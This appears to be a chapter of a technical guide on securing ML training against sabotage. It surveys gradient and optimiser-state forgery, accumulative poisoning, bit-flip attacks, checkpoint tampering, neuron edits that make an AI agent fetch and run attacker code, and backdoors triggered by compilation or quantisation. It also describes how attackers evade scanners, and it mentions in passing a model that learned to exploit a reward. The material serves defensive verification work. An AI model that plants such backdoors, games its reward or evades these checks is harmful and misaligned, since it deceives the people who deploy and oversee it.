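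Knowing v helps an attacker greatly. Suppose two weights have m = 0, but one normally has gradients of about 0.001 and the other of about 1. A forged gradient of 0.03 on each moves the first weight about 700 times as far as the second. The attacker can therefore make large changes to rarely used weights with a gradient of normal length. Recomputing the update from the forged gradient would not expose the forgery, so the team also has to recompute the gradient from the committed batch.

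An older attack prepares the model over many ordinary-looking steps and then ruins it in one. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied models that keep learning from new data. A step on a batch changes the loss on test data by approximately

−η·(test gradient · batch gradient)

Normally the test gradient and the training batch's gradient point in similar directions, so their dot product is positive and the test loss falls. The attacker slowly moves the weights until the model is still accurate but the gradient of one batch, the trigger batch, points in nearly the opposite direction to the test gradient. If the test gradient is (1, 0) and the trigger batch's gradient is (−10, 1), a step with η = 0.1 raises the test loss by about 1.

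Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 normal steps and then poisoned it for 1,000 more. Accuracy was still 82.09% after the poisoning, but a single step on the trigger batch, which contained only clean pictures, cut it to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 poisoning steps, a step on a poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

The fall to 27.66% comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker could edit the gradients directly. When the attacker could make only slight changes to the pictures, accuracy fell by at most about 12 points. Raising the momentum setting μ from 0.9 to 1.1 during the preparation increased the accuracy drop caused by a clean trigger batch from 4.0 to 8.2 points. At 1.1, the influence of old gradients grows instead of fading, so a check that μ is below 1 would detect this change.

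Clipping also helped. With a clipping threshold of 1 instead of 10, the model kept 69.54% accuracy after the trigger batch, but tighter clipping slowed ordinary training.

A team that trains on live data can keep the previous weights until the new ones pass a short accuracy test. The test would catch the collapse, but going back one step wouldn't repair the model, because the earlier weights are still vulnerable to the same batch. The team would have to return to a checkpoint from before the 1,000 poisoned steps.

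### Changing the weights in memory

An attacker can bypass the optimiser by changing the weights between updates. In the DeepVenom attack, Cai and colleagues flipped 11 to 49 bits during fine-tuning and achieved an average attack success rate of 97.8%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than 0.4%. The attacker ran an unprivileged program on the same machine, knew which public model the victim had started from, and had 5% of the victim's data. With 1% of the data, the success rate fell below 50%.

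The full attack ran on ordinary computer memory and was only simulated on a GPU. *GPUHammer* produced at most 8 bit flips on one card. *GPUThor* produced enough for the attack in principle, although the attacker still has to hit the right bits. *GPUThor* also reports that a cloud provider had switched off error correction, so teams that rent GPUs should check this setting.

Flipping a bit in a weight's exponent can make the weight far larger than its neighbours. Cai and colleagues therefore tried limiting each weight to the range of its layer's weights in the original model. This cut the attack's average success rate on two networks to 39.7%. An attacker who planned for the limit raised it back above 90% by flipping about 50 bits instead of 15 to 19.

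Hashing detects small changes to the weights as reliably as large ones. The program hashes the weights after each update and again just before the next forward pass, and the two hashes should match. If a bit flips after the second hash, the next update starts from the wrong weight, and recomputing that update from the weights that were hashed will reveal the difference.

### Tampering with saved checkpoints

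Checkpoints give an attacker more time because they sit in storage. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues) notes that teams also send them to evaluation jobs and pass them between training stages. Anyone with write access at any of these points can replace a file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, someone using a stolen publishing account and someone who intercepts a download as possible attackers.

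In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a model swap attack and recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at every stage. They are less worried about direct edits to the weights, such as adding noise or setting weights to zero, because these leave clear traces. A more recent attack weakens that argument.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. They chose dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions, and rewrote their weights so that each produces part of a command when a trigger appears. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and the command can make an AI agent download and run the attacker's program.

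Editing seven neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters made it produce the command in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. The attacker needed only 23 example sessions to fit the edit. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was only 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400, though Zeng and colleagues call it equally vulnerable. The edited Qwen model still scored close to the original on standard benchmarks. The attack is best suited to the last checkpoint, since further training might weaken the edit.

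Zeng and colleagues also had an AI agent build a detector that needs no clean copy of the model. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints, but also 9.7% of clean ones. At that rate, if one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited, the detector will wrongly flag about 97 of the others. Measuring how far the weights have moved isn't a good alternative, because *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) found the size of the change too weak a signal for reliable backdoor audits. Comparing a checkpoint's hash with one recorded when it was saved will detect any later edit.

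An attacker can also restore an older checkpoint. The file is genuine, so its signature is valid, but restoring it may undo a repair or bring back a backdoor that the team had removed. If the attacker restores the old weights but leaves the data position unchanged, training also skips the batches between the old checkpoint and that position.

Files can end up under the wrong label by accident too. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a widely copied set of checkpoints for the public model Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights under different labels. The files had normal sizes and loaded without errors. The researchers found the problem because they required the checkpoint from each training step to have a different hash. An attacker could get around that rule by changing one bit of the old file, so each signed record should also include the step number.

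The attacker's third option is to edit the optimiser state and leave the weights alone. Suppose √v̂ is 0.5 for some weight and the attacker sets m to −5. With η = 0.001, the next update raises the weight by 0.009. If the new gradients average zero and v stays about the same, the weight rises by 0.09 in total as m decays. Inspecting only the weights in the checkpoint would miss this attack, because the edit is in the optimiser state.

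### Hashing the whole state

The team should hash the weights, both averages, the step counter, the data position and the random generators' state together. If they were hashed separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one checkpoint with the averages from another, and each hash would still match one in the records. *Verde* (2025) hashes the parameters and optimiser state together, *SciCheck* (2026) adds the state of the data augmentation, and *Training Witnesses* commits to the full checkpoint.

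The hash should cover the tensor values in a fixed order, along with the tensors' names and shapes, rather than the checkpoint files. A run that resumes on a different number of GPUs has to split its checkpoint differently, which changes the files without changing any weight.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the float32 weights take 28 gigabytes and Adam's averages take twice as much, 56 gigabytes, so a checkpoint is 84 gigabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes 84 seconds. If the run saves every 1,000 steps and a step takes 10 seconds, hashing adds about 0.8% to the training time, even if training stops while it runs.

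*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) speeds up hashing by dividing the data into chunks, hashing them in parallel on the GPU and then hashing the list of results. If 64 processors each hash an equal share at a gigabyte a second, they finish in about 1.3 seconds. Hashing twice at every 10-second step would still add about 26% to the step time, so between checkpoints the team may prefer a keyed fingerprint that the GPU can compute faster.

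### Linking the records in a chain

The team can chain the checkpoint records like the batch hashes, so that changing an old record changes all the later hashes. In a toy version, each record is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + record, starting from a hash of 0. If an attacker changes the middle record from 34 to 35, its hash and every later hash change too.

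| Record | Original | Hash | Altered | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 34 | 84 + 34 = 118 → 18 | 35 | 84 + 35 = 119 → 19 |
| 3 | 56 | 126 + 56 = 182 → 82 | 56 | 133 + 56 = 189 → 89 |

If the attacker leaves the old hashes in place, record 2 no longer matches its hash of 18. If he recalculates them, the chain ends in 89 instead of the 82 the team published. In this toy version, unlike with SHA-256, he could also change record 3 to 49 to bring the last hash back to 82.

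*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) tested a real chain of ten records. Changing the third set of weights by 0.01 changed all eight hashes from that record onward, so a verifier with a trusted copy of the last hash could detect the edit. The chain covered the weights and batches but not the optimiser state, so an attacker could have edited Adam's averages without changing a hash.

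A chain doesn't prevent rollback by itself. If the attacker deletes record 3, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 18. The team therefore has to keep the latest hash and step number somewhere the attacker can't change. The chain also can't show that a record was correct, because weights corrupted before the program saved them get a valid hash too.

### Restarting the run

Every restart should follow the same procedure:

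1. Get the latest approved record from a separate machine.
2. Load the checkpoint, in a format that can't run code.
3. Hash the whole state in memory, after loading.
4. Compare the hash and step number with the record, and stop if either differs.
5. Repeat one recorded step and compare the update.

Hashing the weights after loading matters because the loading code may alter them. At ByteDance, altered code allegedly replaced invalid values with zeros as it loaded a checkpoint. Hashing the loaded weights would have revealed the change even though the file's own hash still matched.

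The last step is useful for teams that compress the optimiser state, since the restored numbers then differ slightly from the originals. Adam divides by √v̂, so a small error in v can change the update a lot. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accepts a compressed value only if the first update after loading stays within a set tolerance for every gradient the clipping allows, and stores all other values exactly. All 120 test restores passed, but the guarantee covers only that first update. The team should also hash the compressed file, because an attacker could hide small changes within the tolerance.

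The machines that generated training examples for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained on computers around the world, made a similar hash comparison when they downloaded a checkpoint. If the hashes didn't match, they discarded the checkpoint and waited for the next one. A training run shouldn't similarly discard a mismatched checkpoint and fall back to an older one, because an attacker could then force a rollback by damaging the newest file.

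### Separating writing from approval

The training program needs permission to add checkpoints, but not to overwrite or delete them. A separate service should read each new checkpoint, compute its hash and sign the record with a key that the training machines can't access. Someone who steals an engineer's account could then damage the stored files but couldn't sign a replacement.

Sometimes the team has a good reason to return to an older checkpoint, as Anthropic did after its model learned to exploit a reward. A new record in the chain should then name that checkpoint and give the reason, and two people should approve the record. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, so neither approver should be able to use the other's key or order the service to sign without it.

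## Watching the run and judging convergence

A signed checkpoint records the weights at one moment, but the team needs measurements from every step to judge whether training is going well. These measurements take up little space. *SciCheck*, a framework from November 2026 for verifying training in scientific projects, records 13 numbers per step plus one for each layer it tracks. For 100 layers, that is 113 numbers, or 452 bytes, per step, so a log of 100,000 steps takes about 45 megabytes.

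### What to log at every step

The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table lists the most useful quantities to log.

| Quantity | Possible sign of sabotage | Usual honest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Swings while the gradient looks normal | Jumps on an odd batch, or rises along with the gradient if the learning rate is too high |
| Gradient norm | Changes by a fixed factor on some steps | Drifts, with spikes on hard batches |
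| Size of the update | Doesn't fit the gradient and the learning rate | Follows the learning-rate schedule |
| Weight norm | Changes by more than the size of the update | Changes slowly |
| Gradient norm of each layer | One layer changes alone | Neighbouring layers change together |

The last row follows from how the backward pass works. An accidental disturbance in one layer usually spreads to the layers before it, but editing one layer's stored gradient after the pass leaves the other layers' gradients unchanged.

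None of these patterns proves sabotage, but a mismatch between the gradient and the update is hard to explain innocently. Under the basic update rule, a gradient of length 2 and a learning rate of η = 0.1 should give an update of length 0.2. At ByteDance, an altered clipping routine allegedly doubled the gradient while logging normal values, which would have made the update 0.4. Detecting this requires a program outside the altered library that compares the weights before and after the step. With Adam, the program has to recompute the update to get the expected size.

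### Sabotage or a bad learning rate?

In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 4η. An engineer who mistakenly sets η = 0.6 gets a factor of −1.4, so the weight overshoots by more at each step. An attacker who reverses every step at η = 0.1 gets a factor of +1.4. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it nearly doubles at each step in both runs, and the loss curves look identical.

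Halving the learning rate distinguishes the engineer's run from the attacker's. The engineer's factor becomes −0.2 and the run converges, while the attacker's becomes 1.2 and the run still diverges. The logged gradients also differ, changing sign at every step in the engineer's run but keeping the same sign in the attacker's.

Sabotage that only slows training can look like a learning rate that is too low. Suppose an attacker flips the signs of a random 10% of the gradient's entries at every step. The flipped entries push the loss up and cancel the effect of another 10%, so the loss falls at about 80% of its normal speed. A learning rate 20% too low would have the same effect on the loss, but it would also make the updates 20% smaller, while flipping signs doesn't change their size.

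The team can also check how much the loss falls after a small step. On the same batch, it should fall by about η times the squared gradient norm. In the one-weight model with w = 1 and η = 0.01, the predicted fall is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 and the actual fall is 0.0392, or 98% of the prediction. At η = 0.1 the ratio is only 80%, because the gradient shrinks during the step. With a tenth of the signs flipped, the ratio stays near 80% however small the step is. The team should therefore run this test with a much smaller learning rate than in training, on a copy of the model. The test needs one more forward pass, the same dropout masks and enough numerical precision to resolve the small change in loss.

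If the cause is still unclear, the team can restart from a trusted checkpoint on a clean machine. If the run converges normally there, the settings didn't cause the slowdown. If it is just as slow, the problem is in the specification or the data, and somebody should find out who proposed them. An insider can openly suggest a bad learning rate, and the measurements will be the same as if it were an honest mistake.

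### The effective signal

*SciCheck* has a statistic designed for flipped signs, which it calculates from all the entries of the gradient:

effective signal = mean² / (mean² + variance)

The denominator equals the average of the squared entries. The result is 1 if all entries are the same, and close to 0 if positive and negative entries cancel out.

Suppose an attacker flips a random share s of the signs. The squares don't change, so neither does the denominator. A share 1 − s of the entries keep their sign and a share s reverse it, so on average the new mean is

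(1 − s)·mean − s·mean = (1 − 2s)·mean

The effective signal contains the square of the mean, so flipping the signs of a fraction s of the entries reduces it to (1 − 2s)² of its original value. For example, if ten entries all equal 1 and the attacker flips one, the mean drops to 0.8 and the effective signal drops from 1 to 0.64. Flipping 30% leaves 16% of the signal, and flipping half leaves none.

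The verifier trains a reference model and rejects any run whose average effective signal is less than 0.4 times the reference's. Setting (1 − 2s)² = 0.4 gives the smallest share of flips that the check should catch:

s* = ½(1 − √0.4) ≈ 0.18

Honest runs had a slightly weaker signal than the reference, so the real threshold was between 0.14 and 0.18, depending on the network. In the experiments, the check caught every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped. With 10% flipped, it caught no runs on two types of network and 29% of runs on the third.

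The formula also shows that the check misses some tampering. If the attacker flips every sign, s is 1 and (1 − 2s)² is also 1, so the effective signal doesn't change. Doubling the gradient doesn't change it either, because the numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by four. The team therefore still needs to watch the loss and the norms.

### How well SciCheck worked

The trainer posts a full description of the run before it starts, logs the statistics at every step, and commits to the checkpoints after each epoch. The verifier checks the run in two ways. The statistical judge combines the effective signal with a neural network that looks for unusual sequences in the log, and also searches for copied stretches. The spot-check replays ten random 50-step segments from the committed checkpoints.

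*SciCheck* tested this on three small architectures with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a plain network for particle-physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, for handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 runs. The malicious trainers flipped gradient signs, poisoned labels or fabricated part of the run, each at a severity of 10%, 30% or 50%. A fabricator stopped training early and filled the rest of the log with copies of the last genuine epoch plus a little noise.

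| | Plain network | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, both checks | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected, both checks | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| F1, calibrated statistics alone | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Honest runs rejected, statistics alone | 5.2% | 6.7% | 9.6% |

Each comparison had 5 malicious runs and 15 honest ones, so a verifier who rejected every run would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.40. On the convolutional network, a verifier using the statistics alone scored barely above 0.40, but rejected far fewer honest runs.

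The statistical detectors barely distinguished fabricated runs from honest ones. Even the best rated a random fabricated run as more suspicious than a random honest one only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is unsurprising, because most of the fabricated numbers came from genuine training. A trainer could also submit the complete log of a separate honest run, so the statistics can expose only trainers who report them truthfully.

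The spot-check accounted for most of the detections. It rejected every run with flipped signs or poisoned labels, because replaying any segment gave different weights. When 10% of a run was fabricated, 31% to 49% of runs passed, depending on the architecture. At 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. Most of the fabricated runs that passed did so because none of the ten segments drawn was fabricated.

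One run on the convolutional network passed even though the verifier had drawn the segment in which training stopped. Of that segment's 50 steps, 35 were genuine. The replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by 0.58 of the distance the weights had moved, which was within the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was this loose because the network's GPU arithmetic wasn't exactly repeatable. Tampering with a single segment also has a good chance of going undetected, since the spot-check would have drawn that segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

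Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. Few teams could afford that for a large model. The results also come from tiny networks, so the F1 scores may not hold for larger ones, although the formula for the effective signal doesn't depend on network size.

### Why a falling loss doesn't rule out a backdoor

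The loss falls as the model learns a backdoor, just as it does when the model learns anything else. If 0.1% of the training examples are poisoned and the loss on them drops from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by 0.005, a small change in the desired direction.

Test accuracy is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If one ordinary input in a million happens to contain the trigger, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, a wrong answer on that input would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

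The order in which a model learns its examples can also help identify poisoned ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) used the fact that networks often learn a trigger faster than ordinary content, so the loss on poisoned examples falls early. After a few epochs, the defender sets aside the examples with the lowest loss, and later trains the model to unlearn them. Earlier research had found that networks learn clean examples first, but it had tested only simple triggers.

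A later method, *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), needs no separate set of clean data. It makes the model unlearn examples already identified as clean, then retrains it on the rest. This deliberately backdoors the model so that it separates poisoned examples from clean ones more precisely. These methods look for poisoned examples in the dataset, so they can't find a backdoor introduced through the loss code or an edited checkpoint. They may also miss very small amounts of poison, since AiSPY's single picture evaded several filters of a different kind.

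*BackFlush* (2026) measures learning speed after training instead. It adds a new backdoor to the finished model and records the loss at the start. In tests on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this loss was lower if the model already had a backdoor, by about the same amount for one backdoor as for nine. The test needs a similar clean model for comparison.

### Scanning the finished model

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that US intelligence agencies funded from 2020. Its teams settled on two main kinds of backdoor scanner. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor, which takes much more computation but worked better as the models grew.

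A recent scanner from Microsoft makes this search easier by getting the model to output its own trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its continuations under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often output memorised poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in these outputs and puts each in front of ordinary prompts. A phrase is suspicious if it then has little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, yet makes the model's output both more predictable and very different from normal. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

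According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

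The scanner works less well if the trigger is a topic or situation rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsession with a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 free outputs was related to it. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor did, they could reconstruct such triggers for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious outputs, didn't find it.

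Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted base and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers affect each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly, so the raw scores are nearly useless. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. Suppose one token scores 9, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 5, against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The second token is much more suspicious, because its score is 5 standard deviations above the clean average, while the first token's is only 0.4 above.

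The scanner's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with about 360 million parameters each. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the scanner returned "ledger". But when the attacker added the scanner's statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the scanner found neither of the two backdoors tested. Both backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was unchanged.

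Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to find by accepting a lower success rate, which may be enough if many people use the model. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones and tested them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. But in an earlier test on question-answering models, most detectors lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors.

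False alarms are common too, because clean models learn shortcuts that behave like triggers. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may label any grassy picture "cow". Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker can exploit them, so the team should repair them even if nobody planted them.

A clean scan is therefore useful but limited evidence. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor, or if attackers have tested their model on the same scanner.

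### Backdoors that no scanner can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would escape every efficient scanner if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. It gives two versions of this result, which differ in what the inspector can see.

In the black-box version, the inspector can query the model but can't read its weights. The trainer can take any model and add a part that checks for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount. If the signature is valid, the altered model changes its answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so nobody else can find an input on which the original and altered models differ.

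In the white-box version, the inspector sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones, the inspector would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers only two simple types of network, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons.

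The team can't detect the white-box version but can still prevent it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers. The public random number that stops a trainer from searching for a bad seed has the same effect.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer has to be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer knows a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. For example, a first layer that computes x₁ − 2x₂ gives −7 for the input (3, 5). Adding the secret vector (2, 1) changes the input to (5, 6), and the layer still gives −7.

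In a large random layer, finding such a vector is as hard as the problems behind some post-quantum cryptography. The trainer avoids that difficulty by choosing the vector first and then drawing a layer to fit it. This backdoor makes different inputs look alike, so it could hide a change from a detection system, but it doesn't let the trainer choose what the model outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can fool the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner.

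*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to models in everyday use. Its attack edits a trained image classifier, adding a weak pattern to a few columns of weights and hiding it under random noise. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, while accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Three scanners did only slightly better than guessing. The paper proves that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise added. A victim who has the hash of the original weights can still detect the tampering, because the noise changes the hash. For other modern networks, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) only conjectures that a similar backdoor would be undetectable in practice.

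Backdoors planted only through poisoned labels are easier to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together for a learnable trigger and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one.

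This argument assumes that the defender can read the weights and already has labelled examples of the trigger, which are the hardest to get. It also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or edit the weights. For attackers who can choose the function directly, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that efficient defence is sometimes easier than learning the function, but impossible if the attacker can hide how the function works.

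Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by using known properties of the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model is wrong only for 7. To get the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 12, and asks the model for the answers to 19 (7 + 12) and 12. Subtracting them gives the correct answer, 57 − 36 = 21, without ever showing the model the trigger. Most tasks for language models have no such simple rule.

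### Backdoors that appear only after optimisation

Teams often test a model in its original form and then optimise it for deployment. They may compile it, or quantise it by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Both change the rounding, and an attacker can use the difference as part of a trigger.

In the earlier bfloat16 example, the sum was 256 or 258, depending on the order of addition. A neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 256) would output 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the compiler changes the order, the neuron's output shows whether someone has optimised the model.

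Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, turned this idea into a backdoor that needs both a trigger word and an optimised model. The attacker publishes the weights but never touches the victim's software. The attacker first finds where optimisation changes the activations most consistently, then edits some weights to amplify the difference, and finally fine-tunes the later layers to give the chosen answer only when both conditions hold. The table shows average attack success rates for seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks.

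| Deployed version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Compiled with PyTorch Inductor | 85.1% |
| Run with CUDA Graphs, which record and replay GPU operations | 61.7% |
| Quantised to 8-bit integers | 95.4% |
| Attack built for Inductor, then run in the serving program vLLM | 55.3% |

Without optimisation, the models in the Inductor experiments gave the harmless answer to about 89% of triggered inputs, so a test with the right trigger word would usually have found nothing. The tasks had only two possible answers, which made them easy to attack. One unmodified model already gave the attacker's answer to every triggered medical question. The change in the edited models' answers after optimisation is stronger evidence.

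Among the defences tested, fine-tuning the later layers on clean data worked best, cutting the backdoor's success rate to at most 2%. This may not work on other backdoors, since Khilar found that one epoch of clean fine-tuning left a 99% success rate. Higher numerical precision made the backdoor easier to notice in tests, but it still worked 77% of the time.

Comparing the original and optimised models on ordinary prompts would also miss this attack, because both behave normally without the trigger word. So the team has to test suspicious phrases on the optimised model too, using the same compiler, precision and serving software as in deployment.

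### The acceptance procedure

The team should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, and then work through these steps in order:

1. **Confirm which model it is.** Hash the weights and compare them with the last approved record of the run.
2. **Review the log.** Explain every large jump, restart and mismatch between gradient and update. Replay a random sample of steps, since the log itself may be false.
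3. **Build the deployed version.** Compile and quantise the model on a clean machine, then hash the result together with the serving software and its settings.
4. **Test ordinary behaviour on that version.** Report results for each class or type of task, because an average can hide damage to one of them. If 300 random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate on such inputs is probably below 1%.
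5. **Scan for backdoors.** Use at least two scanners that work in different ways. First try them on clean models and on models with known backdoors, including weak ones.
6. **Try the candidate triggers on both versions.** Put each phrase the scanners find into ordinary prompts, and compare the original model's answers with the deployed version's.
7. **Investigate every alarm.** Repair harmful shortcuts as well as planted backdoors, then return to step 3. If the cause lies in the run, go back to a checkpoint from before it began.
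8. **Approve the exact version tested.** A second person signs the hash from step 3. Any later change to the weights, compiler, precision or serving software requires a new build and a repeat of steps 3 to 8.

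## Re-running parts of the training to verify it

A training log can be entirely false, and scanners can miss a backdoor in the finished model, so an auditor can test the record by replaying parts of the training. She loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed it and checks whether she reaches the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so she repeats a random sample, and the size of the sample limits what she can detect.

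### The procedure

The trainer saves the full training state at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. The audit then has five steps:

1. The trainer hashes every checkpoint and batch, and publishes one hash of the whole list.
2. Only then does somebody draw a public random number, which decides which segments the auditor will repeat.
3. The trainer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment and the batches between them. The auditor checks them against the published hash.
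4. She loads the first checkpoint and repeats the steps on her own machine, taking the code and settings from the run specification.
5. She compares her result with the second checkpoint.

A trainer who knew beforehand which segments the auditor would repeat could train those honestly and falsify the rest. The selection also must not depend on the published hash alone, or the trainer could search for a hash that selects only honest segments, just as he could search for a bad seed. If 100 of 1,000 segments are false and the auditor repeats 29 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 1 in 22.

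The auditor also has to check that the segments join into one run. In the one-weight model, a step from 1 leads to 1.2, and a step from 1.3 leads to 1.38. Replaying these steps finds no error, even though no training took the weight from 1.2 to 1.3. A single list of checkpoints rules out such jumps, because each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. The first entry has to match the initial weights in the specification, and the last has to match the delivered model. Each entry also has to include the optimiser state, because an attacker could otherwise change that state between segments.

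### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a share s of the segments is false. The first draw misses them all with probability 1 − s. If it does, the pool has lost an honest segment and still contains all the false ones, so the next draw is slightly more likely to hit one. The chance that k draws all miss is therefore at most

(1 − s)ᵏ

For example, if 2 of 20 segments are false, a verifier who re-runs three different segments chosen at random will miss both false ones with probability 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 = 0.716, just under the bound of 0.9³ = 0.729.

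For s = 0.1, the bound is 5.2% after 28 draws and 4.7% after 29, so 29 draws give at least a 95% chance of detection, whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one false segment in a run of 1,000.

| False segments | 29 draws | 299 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 25.6% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 29.9% |

If only one segment is false, the auditor's chance of detecting it equals the share of the run that she repeats, so a 95% chance would require repeating 950 of 1,000 segments. Shorter segments don't improve her chance, because if she halves their length and repeats the same number of steps, she draws twice as many segments from a pool twice as large.

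Sampling therefore works well against a provider who wants to save money, because saving a tenth of the cost means skipping a tenth of the work, but it works badly against someone planting a backdoor. The clean-data backdoors on CIFAR-10 took only three to five batches, which fit into one segment, and the backdoor made by editing seven neurons took no training. The auditor should always repeat the last segment as well as the random ones, because no later training can weaken a change made there. A change in any other segment still has a good chance of going undetected.

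### Why honest replays differ

Even an honest replay may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly, because rounding and the order of arithmetic can introduce small differences, called numerical drift, as in the bfloat16 sums. That order can depend on the GPU model, the software version and even which of the GPU's many small processors finishes first.

These differences shrink in the one-weight model, because each step multiplies the distance between two runs by 0.6, but in a large network some of them grow over later steps. If a difference of one ten-millionth grows by 1% per step, it reaches 0.002 after 1,000 steps.

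In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, using the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. They measured how far the repeat drifted from the original, as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently from different initial weights. The drift was about 0.1% when they repeated a single step and 95.5% when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps, so the honest copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

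This is why the auditor starts every segment from the recorded weights instead of her own earlier result. She then has to handle only the drift within each segment, either by making the arithmetic identical or by allowing a tolerance.

### Making the arithmetic identical

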